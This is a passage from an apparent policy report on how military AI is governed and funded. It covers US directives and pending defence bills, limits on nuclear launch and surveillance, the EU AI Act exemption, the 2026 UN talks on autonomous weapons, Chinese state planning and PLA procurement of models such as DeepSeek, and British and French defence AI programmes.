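On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year. The deadline passed in early September, but by late November the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or change an AI system that troops depend on, according to the White House's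 *Fact Sheet* (2026). Under the policy that Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump’s national security AI memo gets right and leaves unresolved*, the military chain of command, not outside regulators, is accountable for how the military uses AI.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine may give a better idea of what officials want from the revision. In April they approved a new version without announcing it. The doctrine says a person currently initiates each action, but it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it also says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but provides none. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a person is "always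 in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing present practice, which the directive would allow the Pentagon to change.

### What an acceleration order can waive

Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that do not come from statute. The main limits divide as follows:

| Limit | Source | Can an executive order or Pentagon decision remove it? |
|---|---|---|
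| Distinction, proportionality and precautions | Treaties and customary law, with criminal statutes for serious crimes | No |
| Legal review of new weapons | Pentagon policy | Yes, although the duties above remain |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Yes |
| Telling Congress about waivers and changes to the directive | Defence acts | No |
| Human decision to use nuclear weapons | Mainly presidential policy | Largely yes |
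| Court approval for wiretapping in the United States | The Constitution and surveillance statutes | No |
| Use of personal data bought from companies | Mostly internal rules | Largely yes |
| "Responsible AI" principles | A 2021 Pentagon memo | Yes |

No US statute plainly forbids AI from launching a nuclear weapon. The fiscal 2025 defence act declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The declaration gives officials guidance from Congress, but it is weaker than a ban. The Biden administration promised to keep a person involved in these decisions, but that promise does not bind later presidents.

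The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prevent AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A ban on AI in launch decisions would still allow AI in early warning, where a false alarm could mislead the person deciding whether to launch.

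**Domestic surveillance.** The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, and officials who knowingly evade it can go to prison. The Posse Comitatus Act bars the armed forces from most domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. Under the Privacy Act, agencies generally may not keep records of how Americans exercise their right to free speech, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement.

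These laws are weaker for data that companies sell. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police normally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a person's movements from a phone company. It did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a data broker. Pentagon rules approved by the attorney general restrict how analysts use Americans' data, but the executive branch can rewrite them. AI can combine millions of purchased records into profiles that no team of analysts would have had time to compile.

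The Senate bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association found the bill's protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

**The fiscal 2026 act** mostly encourages the military to use AI. Lawfare cites new Army, Navy and Air Force pilot programmes for ground vehicles as an example. But section 1061 requires the defence secretary to tell Congress about any waiver of Directive 3000.09, as AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* explains. The secretary has 30 days to describe the weapon, justify the waiver and state how long it will last, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. An earlier act requires notice of changes to the directive itself. Hegseth can still relax the rules as long as he informs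 Congress, and he doesn't need a waiver for any requirement he removes from the directive.

Section 1533 of the act also creates a team to set standards for assessing AI models, and section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to study advanced AI, including AGI. ARI's *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA* counts both sections among the act's successes. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and LawAI, a legal research group, warns that its busy members may delegate the work to officials with less authority.

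The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would put much of Directive 3000.09 into statute and make it stricter. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the system would have to record why it selected a target. The Pentagon's independent test office would check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The bill would also create a record of failures and near misses. The same senators urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

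The Senate bill would override Trump's June memorandum by barring the Pentagon from removing people from the chain of decisions that leads to a strike, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The House bill would order updates to the policies on AI and autonomous weapons. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress agrees on a compromise first, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The rules could still return in the next bill, because they largely follow a proposal by Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate committee that writes it.

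### European law

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. EU governments insisted on this exclusion because the EU treaties leave national security to them. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so if a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, the hospital version must comply. An army system comes under the act if a city police force later adopts it for ordinary policing. A developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must meet the act's duties for such models, even if one of its customers is a defence ministry.

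Other European rules still limit military AI. Every EU member must carry out weapons reviews under Article 36. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life. The court in Strasbourg has examined how Germany investigated a 2009 airstrike in Afghanistan, although it often lacks jurisdiction over active fighting abroad. EU export rules cover weapons and dual-use technology. The European Defence Fund cannot pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without meaningful human control, except for some defensive systems, but a member state could still develop such a weapon with its own money.

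### The UN talks of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At their review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026, they agreed to develop an international instrument within two years but did not agree that it would be legally binding. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

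Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and that one objection can block a decision because the convention works by consensus. Russia's procedural objections also led to the cancellation of some formal meetings. Ukraine, which uses drones heavily in its defence, was among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but many of them had evidently not committed to a binding one.

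Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrictions on the rest. Some observers and former officers think governments should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs succeeded this way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be stricter than anything the convention produces, but it might not bind the countries with the most advanced weapons of this kind.

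### Whether existing law is enough

The Pentagon argues that existing law and commanders' responsibility for every decision already limit military AI. There are good arguments for this position. Attacking civilians is just as illegal with an AI system as with a rifle, and rules written for one technology can become outdated. Better software could also protect civilians by detecting a school that a tired analyst has missed. Even Just Security, which calls for new safeguards, agrees that legal responsibility remains with people. The Pentagon can also point to its revised targeting doctrine, which pays more attention to reducing civilian harm.

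Critics mainly doubt that people can carry out these duties at the speed AI allows. The military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, ten times as many as it could process before Maven. Five teams working around the clock would have had about seven minutes to check each target, while fifty teams would have had over an hour. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war, so the total alone does not prove that the checks were careless.

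People also tend to trust a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, reportedly often treated its recommendations as if a person had made the decision. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time overall and 30% of the time in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts. Newer versions may be far better, but the Pentagon has not published their error rates.

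The Government Accountability Office found gaps in the Pentagon's internal safeguards too. In October 2026 it reported on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 current AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's responsible AI principles. But four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Only three of the ten authorised posts in the Pentagon's responsible AI division were filled in February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the Pentagon relies on these safeguards when it argues against new law.

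The Pentagon is right that the duties need little change. The law is much less clear about how well a targeting system must work and how much checking an officer must do before relying on it. The requirement to do "everything feasible" is weak if commanders set a pace that leaves too little time for careful checking. Several of the 2026 Senate bills address testing. Elissa Slotkin's would require evidence that an AI system used for force makes no more errors than trained people, and Adam Schiff's would require tests in places with a realistic civilian presence. None of them specifies how much time an officer needs to examine a recommendation.

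## How China organises its effort

The Chinese Communist Party sets the goals for AI, and ministries, provinces, state funds and companies carry them out, often in competition with one another. Companies build the best models, as they do in the United States. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Party, buys or downloads these models. Official plans are mostly about spreading AI through the economy, and there is little public evidence that China runs a central project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI).

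### From the Party to the companies

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 shows how the Party's priorities become government policy. In October 2025 the Party's leadership body published the *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), which set the priorities. The State Council, China's cabinet, then wrote the plan and presented it to the legislature, as the council's *Main Objectives and Major Tasks for the 15th Five-Year Plan Period* describes. The legislature, which has never rejected such a plan, approved it on 12 March 2026, according to Xinhua, the state news agency.

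Ministries turn the plan into programmes. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, coordinates computing centres, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for the chip and software industries. A Party commission created in 2023 oversees science and technology policy across the government. Provinces and cities write their own versions of the plan and provide much of the funding. Their leaders depend on the Party for promotion, so they have reason to back Beijing's new priorities, even if a neighbouring province is building the same thing.

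National laboratories lead the most important state research projects. Under the plan, according to Euclera's English translation, companies that lead national projects are also supposed to get more freedom to choose the technical approach and their partners, and to decide how to divide the money.

The armed forces have a separate chain of command under the Central Military Commission, chaired by Party leader Xi Jinping. Under the plan, they are to speed up work on "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and develop an "intelligent military system", but it gives no budget or number of systems. Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, calls the plan sturdy in some respects and "frail, even non-existent, in others".

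### The "new whole-nation system" and military-civil fusion

Under the "new whole-nation system", the state concentrates money, researchers and institutions on a few technologies it considers vital. In the older version, state institutes working under central orders built China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. The new one also uses companies and competition. The plan mentions open contests for projects, several teams competing to solve the same problem, prizes, and subsidies that officials pay only after seeing results.

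The plan calls for "unconventional measures" in six priority areas: integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models are not among them, although the chips they run on are. The next section includes AI as one of several frontier sciences. The list of priorities is not exhaustive, but it suggests that Beijing considers hardware its more urgent weakness.

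Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, firms, staff and facilities between civilian and military bodies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms manufacturers to make civilian goods. President Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007, and under Xi civilian companies also help to modernise the military. Officials now use the term less often in public, but the five-year plan keeps the idea, calling for common military and civilian standards and a better way for the military to adopt civilian advances.

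The policy relies on incentives as well as orders. Subsidies and tax breaks encourage technology companies to adapt their products for the military, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A company that completes a public contract may also gain access to more profitable contracts that the PLA awards by invitation.

### What "AI Plus" directs

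The main policy for spreading AI is "AI Plus", which the State Council (2025) issued in August 2025. It covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Defence is not one of them, though the section on governance calls for using AI to protect national security.

The policy's main target is for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it does not explain what the percentage measures. Smart devices include phones, computers, cars and wearables, so China could come close to the target through ordinary phone sales, even if factories and hospitals made little use of AI.

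Officials are also to support AI chips and very large computing clusters, open public datasets, and tolerate some failures when organisations try out new uses. Universities are encouraged to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects. Separate documents apply the policy to particular industries. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* includes a plan to select 1,000 model companies, and *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025) covers energy. Both translations come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University where McFaul and his co-authors also work.

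The policy continues a 2017 plan to make China a global leader in AI by 2030, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*. It also suits a country short of advanced chips. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) argues that Chinese developers attract users by publishing their models' weights and charging little. These users help improve the models, which attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

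### How much money there is

Nobody outside the Chinese government can give a reliable total for state spending on AI. Much of the money passes through investment funds, which announce how much they hope to invest over many years. Adding the 2024 chip fund to the 2025 AI fund would count some money twice, because the first helped finance the second. The five-year plan also relies on a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund. Officials said in 2025 that the fund should attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years, but that figure includes private and local money and covers several technologies besides AI.

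Cities subsidise computing with vouchers that companies can use to pay for processing time. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these in 2025, and Shenzhen has offered up to 500 million yuan a year. Some provinces also reduce electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips. These subsidies help small developers, but provinces have also built data centres that few customers wanted. By early 2025, Chinese media reported that much of the new capacity stood idle. In response, the five-year plan includes a national system to monitor computing power and match it with users.

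China's official defence figures do not show how much it spends on military AI. The defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan ($249 billion). The most detailed breakdown the government has published divides spending only into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Some military research is probably funded from other budgets.

Outside estimates of China's AI spending use different evidence. Bank of America forecast total AI investment in China for 2025. In 2021 CSET estimated the PLA's yearly AI spending from a sample of contracts, and McFaul and colleagues later added up the values in public award notices.

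| Figure | Amount | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund, 2024 | $47.5 billion | Registered capital | Covers the whole chip industry over about 15 years |
| National AI fund, 2025 | $8.2 billion | Capital promised by its partners | Overlaps with the chip fund |
| All AI investment in China, 2025 | Up to $98 billion, including $56 billion from government | Bank of America forecast | Outsiders cannot check the government's share |
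| PLA spending on AI, per year | More than $1.6 billion | CSET estimate from 2020 contracts | Secret purchases may differ from public ones |
| Public PLA contracts related to AI, 2023 and 2024 | $535.5 million | Sum of the values in notices, by McFaul and colleagues | Excludes secret contracts, and 27% of notices give no value |

The last row works out at about $268 million a year, a sixth of CSET's earlier estimate. Spending has probably not fallen. The later figure counts only what the PLA chose to publish, while the earlier one was meant to cover unpublished spending too. Neither figure is directly comparable with the Pentagon's $46 billion request, which is for infrastructure.

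### What the army's procurement notices contain

The PLA publishes some of its requests for bids and some of the resulting awards. McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), by CSET researchers, uses more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. Both teams searched for keywords and used language models to help sort the results. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024), by the Dutch data company Datenna, counts 1,617 notices since 2020 with the Chinese words for "smart" or "intelligence" in their headings. Datenna later reported that it took them from a collection of more than 850,000 military procurement records. Its simpler method could include a "smart" security gate and miss a drone contract without either word in its heading. Because the methods differ,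 the three totals do not show a trend.

In McFaul's dataset, the number of awards rose by about 20%, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. Their stated value rose by 12.5%.

In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more:

- **State-owned companies** won the largest contracts, worth about $747,000 on average. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars and command systems, came first with 90 contracts.
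- **Research institutions** won 423 contracts. Nearly half went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close military ties.
- **Nontraditional vendors**, companies that do not report any state ownership, made up 72% of the 338 and won 764 contracts. Their average contract was worth about $170,000. The most successful was iFlytek Digital, a speech and translation company, with 20.

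State companies took about 63% of the stated value of contracts won by these 338 organisations, and nontraditional vendors took 26%. Private companies now dominate the PLA's AI purchases only in the number of suppliers and contracts. Many of these vendors also have indirect ties to the state that they do not mention on their websites, so calling them private overstates their independence.

Public notices may exaggerate the role of newcomers. Probasco and colleagues explain that the PLA published its requests partly to reach companies it had not worked with before. A long-standing missile manufacturer can receive a secret order that is never advertised. The notices are good evidence that the PLA buys from civilian companies, but not of those companies' share of all military AI work.

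### What the PLA wants AI to do

Many of the requests are for software that helps officers make decisions. The PLA wants systems that forecast unrest from news and social media, combine reports from many sensors, and suggest targets. Chinese military writers have long worried about the quality of the PLA's officers, and Probasco and colleagues think the PLA hopes such software will compensate for their shortcomings. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne devices at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

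Other requests were aimed at American strengths, especially ships, submarines and satellites. The PLA also wanted tools to make and detect deepfakes, recognise people by the way they walk, and recover deleted data. Budgets were usually small and deadlines short, often three to six months. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, but these are unlikely to appear in public tenders.

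A request proves that a military unit wanted something and was willing to advertise for it, and an award notice proves that the unit chose a supplier. Neither proves that the supplier delivered a working product, that troops use it, or that senior commanders consider it important. Outsiders also cannot easily check the requests. Probasco and colleagues say the requests are no longer online, and they do not cite individual documents because the documents are sensitive.

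### DeepSeek in military systems

DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, became well known in early 2025 when it released a capable model with open weights. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi that February. In October, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from 2025 and only one that named Qwen, but could not verify all of the documents Jamestown had seen. Dozens is a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

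The tasks in the PLA's tenders range from office work to combat. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Others wanted to control groups of uncrewed vehicles, practise cyberattacks or produce propaganda. The PLA does not need DeepSeek's cooperation for this, because another contractor can download the weights and build a product around them. The tenders therefore do not show that DeepSeek itself works for the military.

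Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Jamestown examined. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi company that sells servers with Huawei chips and has clearance for classified work. It has since been barred from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents.

Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful the models are. Some at the National University of Defense Technology praise their low computing needs, which would help on drones and in places where an enemy jams communications. Others warn of unstable answers, tests on small samples and "over-aggressive target assignments". Experts at an army academy argued that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small vehicles and that its "more compact" V3 would be better, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the full versions are the same size. The experts may have meant smaller derivatives,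 but the comparison suggests that an article in a Chinese military journal may be poor evidence of what the PLA can do.

### What the law requires of companies

Chinese law gives a company little room to refuse the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or security services need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property during a mobilisation, but it must compensate the owners.

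These laws contain limits, such as a duty on intelligence agencies to respect lawful rights, but Chinese courts are not independent of the Party. No Chinese AI company is known to have sued the military over its terms, as Anthropic did in the United States. The laws show what officials could demand, but other evidence is needed to establish what they have demanded and how much companies have handed over.

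The PLA writes many of its own rules. The Data Security Law leaves the rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public, not to internal military tools. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires China to review new weapons, but China does not publish the results. At UN talks in 2022, China proposed banning only autonomous weapons that have several extreme features at once, including that nobody can stop them after launch, so the ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch. In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

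### Chip controls as an outside limit

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions affect companies that train frontier models more than they affect military units that only want to run them. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signals. Sixteen chips fill only about two servers, but they are enough to run such models. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, some for chips that exporters could still sell legally. Another PLA unit tried to rent Nvidia chips through a supercomputing provider instead of buying them.

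Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the PLA would not rely on American chips because of the security risk. Many of the requests require domestic technology, which supports his argument, but others specify Nvidia products. McFaul and Bresnick cannot tell from the requests how many chips the PLA received.

They conclude that stricter controls would slow the PLA by slowing the companies whose models it uses. This is plausible for future models, but export controls can't remove weights that the PLA has already downloaded. In December 2025 the Trump administration began to allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, but Beijing has told AI companies to use fewer foreign chips.

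### Whether China has a central AGI project

Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, said in 2024 that China was racing to build AGI, a claim often used to argue for an American crash programme. William Hannas and colleagues at CSET made a more detailed case in a 2025 study of Wuhan, arguing that China is pursuing its own route to AGI by placing AI in factories, streets and public services, where it can learn from the physical world.

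This view has some official support. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to AGI in April 2023. The five-year plan includes exploring "pathways towards general AI" and building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". A state-backed institute in Beijing has AGI in its name. DeepSeek and Alibaba both say they want to build AGI. In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly restricted foreign travel by some of its staff.

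A central project would need one body to direct the work, pool chips from rival companies and control the resulting model. Public evidence suggests that China has no such project. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other developers compete with one another, and most Chinese developers publish their model weights, which they would be unlikely to do in a secret national programme. None of the dated targets in "AI Plus" concerns AGI. The brain-inspired system is one item in the plan's neuroscience section, next to treatments for brain disease.

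McFaul and Bresnick, American researchers who study the PLA, write that, as far as they know, commercial laboratories and not the government are developing China's most capable models. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon's December 2025 report credited the commercial and academic sectors with China's progress on language models. Jamestown describes the state as focused on applying AI and spreading its use. Bego thinks China is better placed in the races to spread AI and to find uses for it than in the race to build the most advanced AI.

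The PLA's tenders are some evidence against a secret military project, since units would have less reason to ask contractors for DeepSeek if the military had a far better model of its own. But the tenders cannot rule one out, because a secret project might not share its model with an ordinary unit in Anhui. The scale of such a project is a stronger reason to doubt that it exists. A project at the frontier would need a very large number of advanced chips, which are scarce in China, and would have to take them from companies that already complain of shortages. Small classified research programmes could easily exist unnoticed by outsiders, but a central project large enough to overtake the leading companies would be much harder to hide.

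This could change before the plan ends. Officials are to study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and the state could later reserve one for a single model. It would be a stronger sign of a central project if leading developers stopped publishing model weights at the same time, or if their best researchers moved together into a state laboratory.

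## Programmes in other countries

Governments that cannot match US or Chinese spending have to choose which parts of military AI to own. They can buy American models, pay domestic companies to build alternatives, or run open-weight models on their own computers. Most combine these methods.

Countries pursue sovereign AI, the policy of reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, to different degrees. Bego describes China and, to a lesser extent, the EU as aiming for their own capabilities at every layer, from chips to finished software. Smaller powers more often keep only their most sensitive systems under national control, divide their purchases between American and Chinese suppliers, or specialise in something that other countries need. She thinks full self-sufficiency is out of reach for everyone except possibly China. A ministry that runs a domestic model in its own data centre may still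 need American chips.

### Britain's Sovereign AI Unit

Britain invests small amounts in many companies. The technology department launched the Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026 with up to £500 million, and by November the Cabinet Office was announcing its investments. The unit works like a venture capital fund and typically buys shares worth £1 million to £10 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*. It also offers start-ups computing time, quick visa decisions and help with selling to the government.

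Its first shareholding was in Callosum, whose software makes different kinds of chips work together. Six other companies received computing time, as the government announced in *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* (2026). One of them, Cosine, develops coding models for defence and national security. These models can run entirely on a customer's own computers.

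Each start-up can receive up to a million GPU hours, equivalent to about 114 chips running for a year. The hours come from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. In three months Sovereign AI received over 200 applications for more than 67 million hours, according to its *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could not supply that much in a year even if it had no other users. The government doubled the start-ups' allocation in June and plans a £750 million supercomputer, but not until 2030. More than half of that money is for chips, including £150 million promised in advance for new designs from start-ups and British firms, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

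The unit's military connections grew in November, when it invested in Agon, which is building a "virtual battlefield" for training and testing autonomous defence systems. A separate government fund for national security technology joined the same $70 million funding round, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026).

On 2 December the government announced the first two contracts from the unit's £180 million procurement programme. Arondite will receive £3.1 million to let the defence ministry switch between suppliers' AI models without replacing the underlying systems. The Royal Navy and an army air assault brigade already use Arondite's platform. Doubleword will receive £2 million to run open-weight models for the government on British computers, and it aims to halve the cost of each unit of output. The companies keep the intellectual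 property they create (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). The two contracts make up less than 3% of the programme's money, so it is too early to judge the results.

### The British defence ministry's own programmes

The Ministry of Defence has separate money for AI under *The Defence Investment Plan*, which it published in summer 2026. The plan gives £100 million each to the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID) and Project Frontier. Together they receive less than 0.1% of the roughly £298 billion the plan sets out for defence over four years.

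Taskforce RAID answers directly to the chief of the defence staff, the head of the armed forces. It works in periods of six to nine months on military planning, intelligence analysis, autonomous systems, and operations where an enemy disrupts communications. Project Frontier prepares the ministry for much more powerful AI, starting with tools that reduce its exposure to cyberattacks, according to *DefTech and the DIP*, an analysis by the technology industry's trade association, techUK.

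Much more money goes to the Digital Targeting Web, a network that connects sensors, commanders and weapons. TechUK reports £740 million until 2030 on top of an earlier £1 billion. The government's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* rounds the total up to "nearly £2 billion". The army's part, Project ASGARD, receives £370 million until 2030. British forces in Estonia already use ASGARD to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it, according to Defence Leaders.

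In January 2026 Britain's Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop targeting software for ASGARD over four years. They include Anduril and Oracle from the United States and Helsing from Germany. Campaigners at Drone Wars UK object to the programme, and critics warn that faster targeting will inevitably kill more civilians, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The ministry says that it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon and that people must have "context-appropriate" involvement. Soldiers have used ASGARD in Estonia, but that does not show how often it identifies the right target.

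The ministry may find it harder to deliver its plans than to fund them. It must save over £10 billion by 2030, and techUK's members complain of delays in appointing the people who approve contracts. The Digital Backbone, the network the targeting web depends on, has had setbacks for five years. Political leadership has also been unstable. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that the defence secretary changed twice over the summer and the prime minister once.

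### France

France concentrates more of its effort in one military agency. The defence ministry created AMIAD, its agency for defence AI, in 2024 and planned to give it about €300 million a year. AMIAD's director answers to the defence minister through a committee that includes the heads of the armed forces and of weapons procurement, according to a ministry instruction. By October 2024 the agency was about to hire its hundredth engineer, and the ministry was setting up 15 data and AI centres close to military users.

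The agency's main asset is a classified supercomputer called Asgard, unrelated to the British project of the same name. The ministry ordered it from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French company Orange, and put it at Mont-Valérien, a military site just outside Paris. The OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025) dates the inauguration to September 2025.

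France can use Asgard to train and run models on secret data that must not leave a secure site. An intelligence unit could, for example, adapt a general model to its own reports without sending them to a commercial cloud. Defence companies can also use the machine for confidential work. The ministry calls Asgard Europe's most powerful classified AI system. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because other countries might keep their own systems secret.

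The models come partly from Mistral, a private company in Paris. AMIAD signed a cooperation agreement with Mistral in March 2025, and a three-year framework agreement followed in December. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* lists the intended uses as data analysis, staff work and operational decisions. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* reports that the agreement covers the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's mapping service. The commission designs France's nuclear warheads, which may explain why France wants a domestic supplier, though the agreement does not show that anyone uses Mistral's models to design weapons.

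AMIAD also works with Airbus on adding AI to military information systems, and the ministry has started a programme for autonomous robots that operate in groups. France has a secure computer, a domestic model supplier and an agency to connect them, which is more than most countries its size have. It has published little about how much AI has improved its staff's speed or accuracy.

### The European Union

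The EU has no army of its own and supports military AI mainly by paying for research. It has also created shared computing sites called AI factories, which give researchers and companies access to European supercomputers. It had chosen 19 sites by October 2025. The largest of the supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The European Commission also plans several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each and wants to raise €20 billion for them from public and private investors.

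The EU's AI factories mainly serve civilian users. EU law reserved most of the bloc's research money for civilian work, though the Commission has begun to open some start-up funding to dual-use companies. A company could still train a civilian model at an AI factory and later sell a version of it to an army.

The EU funds military research separately through the European Defence Fund, which has roughly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027 across all technologies. Projects normally need at least three organisations from three countries. The fund can cover the full cost of research but usually only a fifth of the cost of a prototype, so national governments have to pay most of the rest. Companies controlled from a country outside the scheme can take part only with security guarantees, which favours European AI developers over American ones.

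This division comes from the EU treaties. Article 41 of the Treaty on European Union forbids spending the EU budget on operations with military or defence implications. The Commission can fund defence research under the treaties' rules on industry and research. It could help companies develop an AI system for artillery, but it could not pay an army to use that system in a war. National governments decide whether to buy and deploy the system.

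The EU's 27 governments spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, according to Bego, so most of Europe's buying power remains with them. She sees their fragmented efforts as a major obstacle for European technology and defence companies. A developer may have to satisfy many ministries with different rules, while an American competitor can start with one very large customer.

### Israel, Ukraine and Asia

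**Israel** created an administration for AI and autonomy inside its defence ministry in January 2025. Unit 8200, its signals intelligence unit, has reportedly trained a language model on a very large collection of intercepted Arabic conversations. Few countries have such data or so many technology workers with military experience. Bego cites an index that ranks Israel's AI industry seventh in the world, although its economy is the 29th largest.

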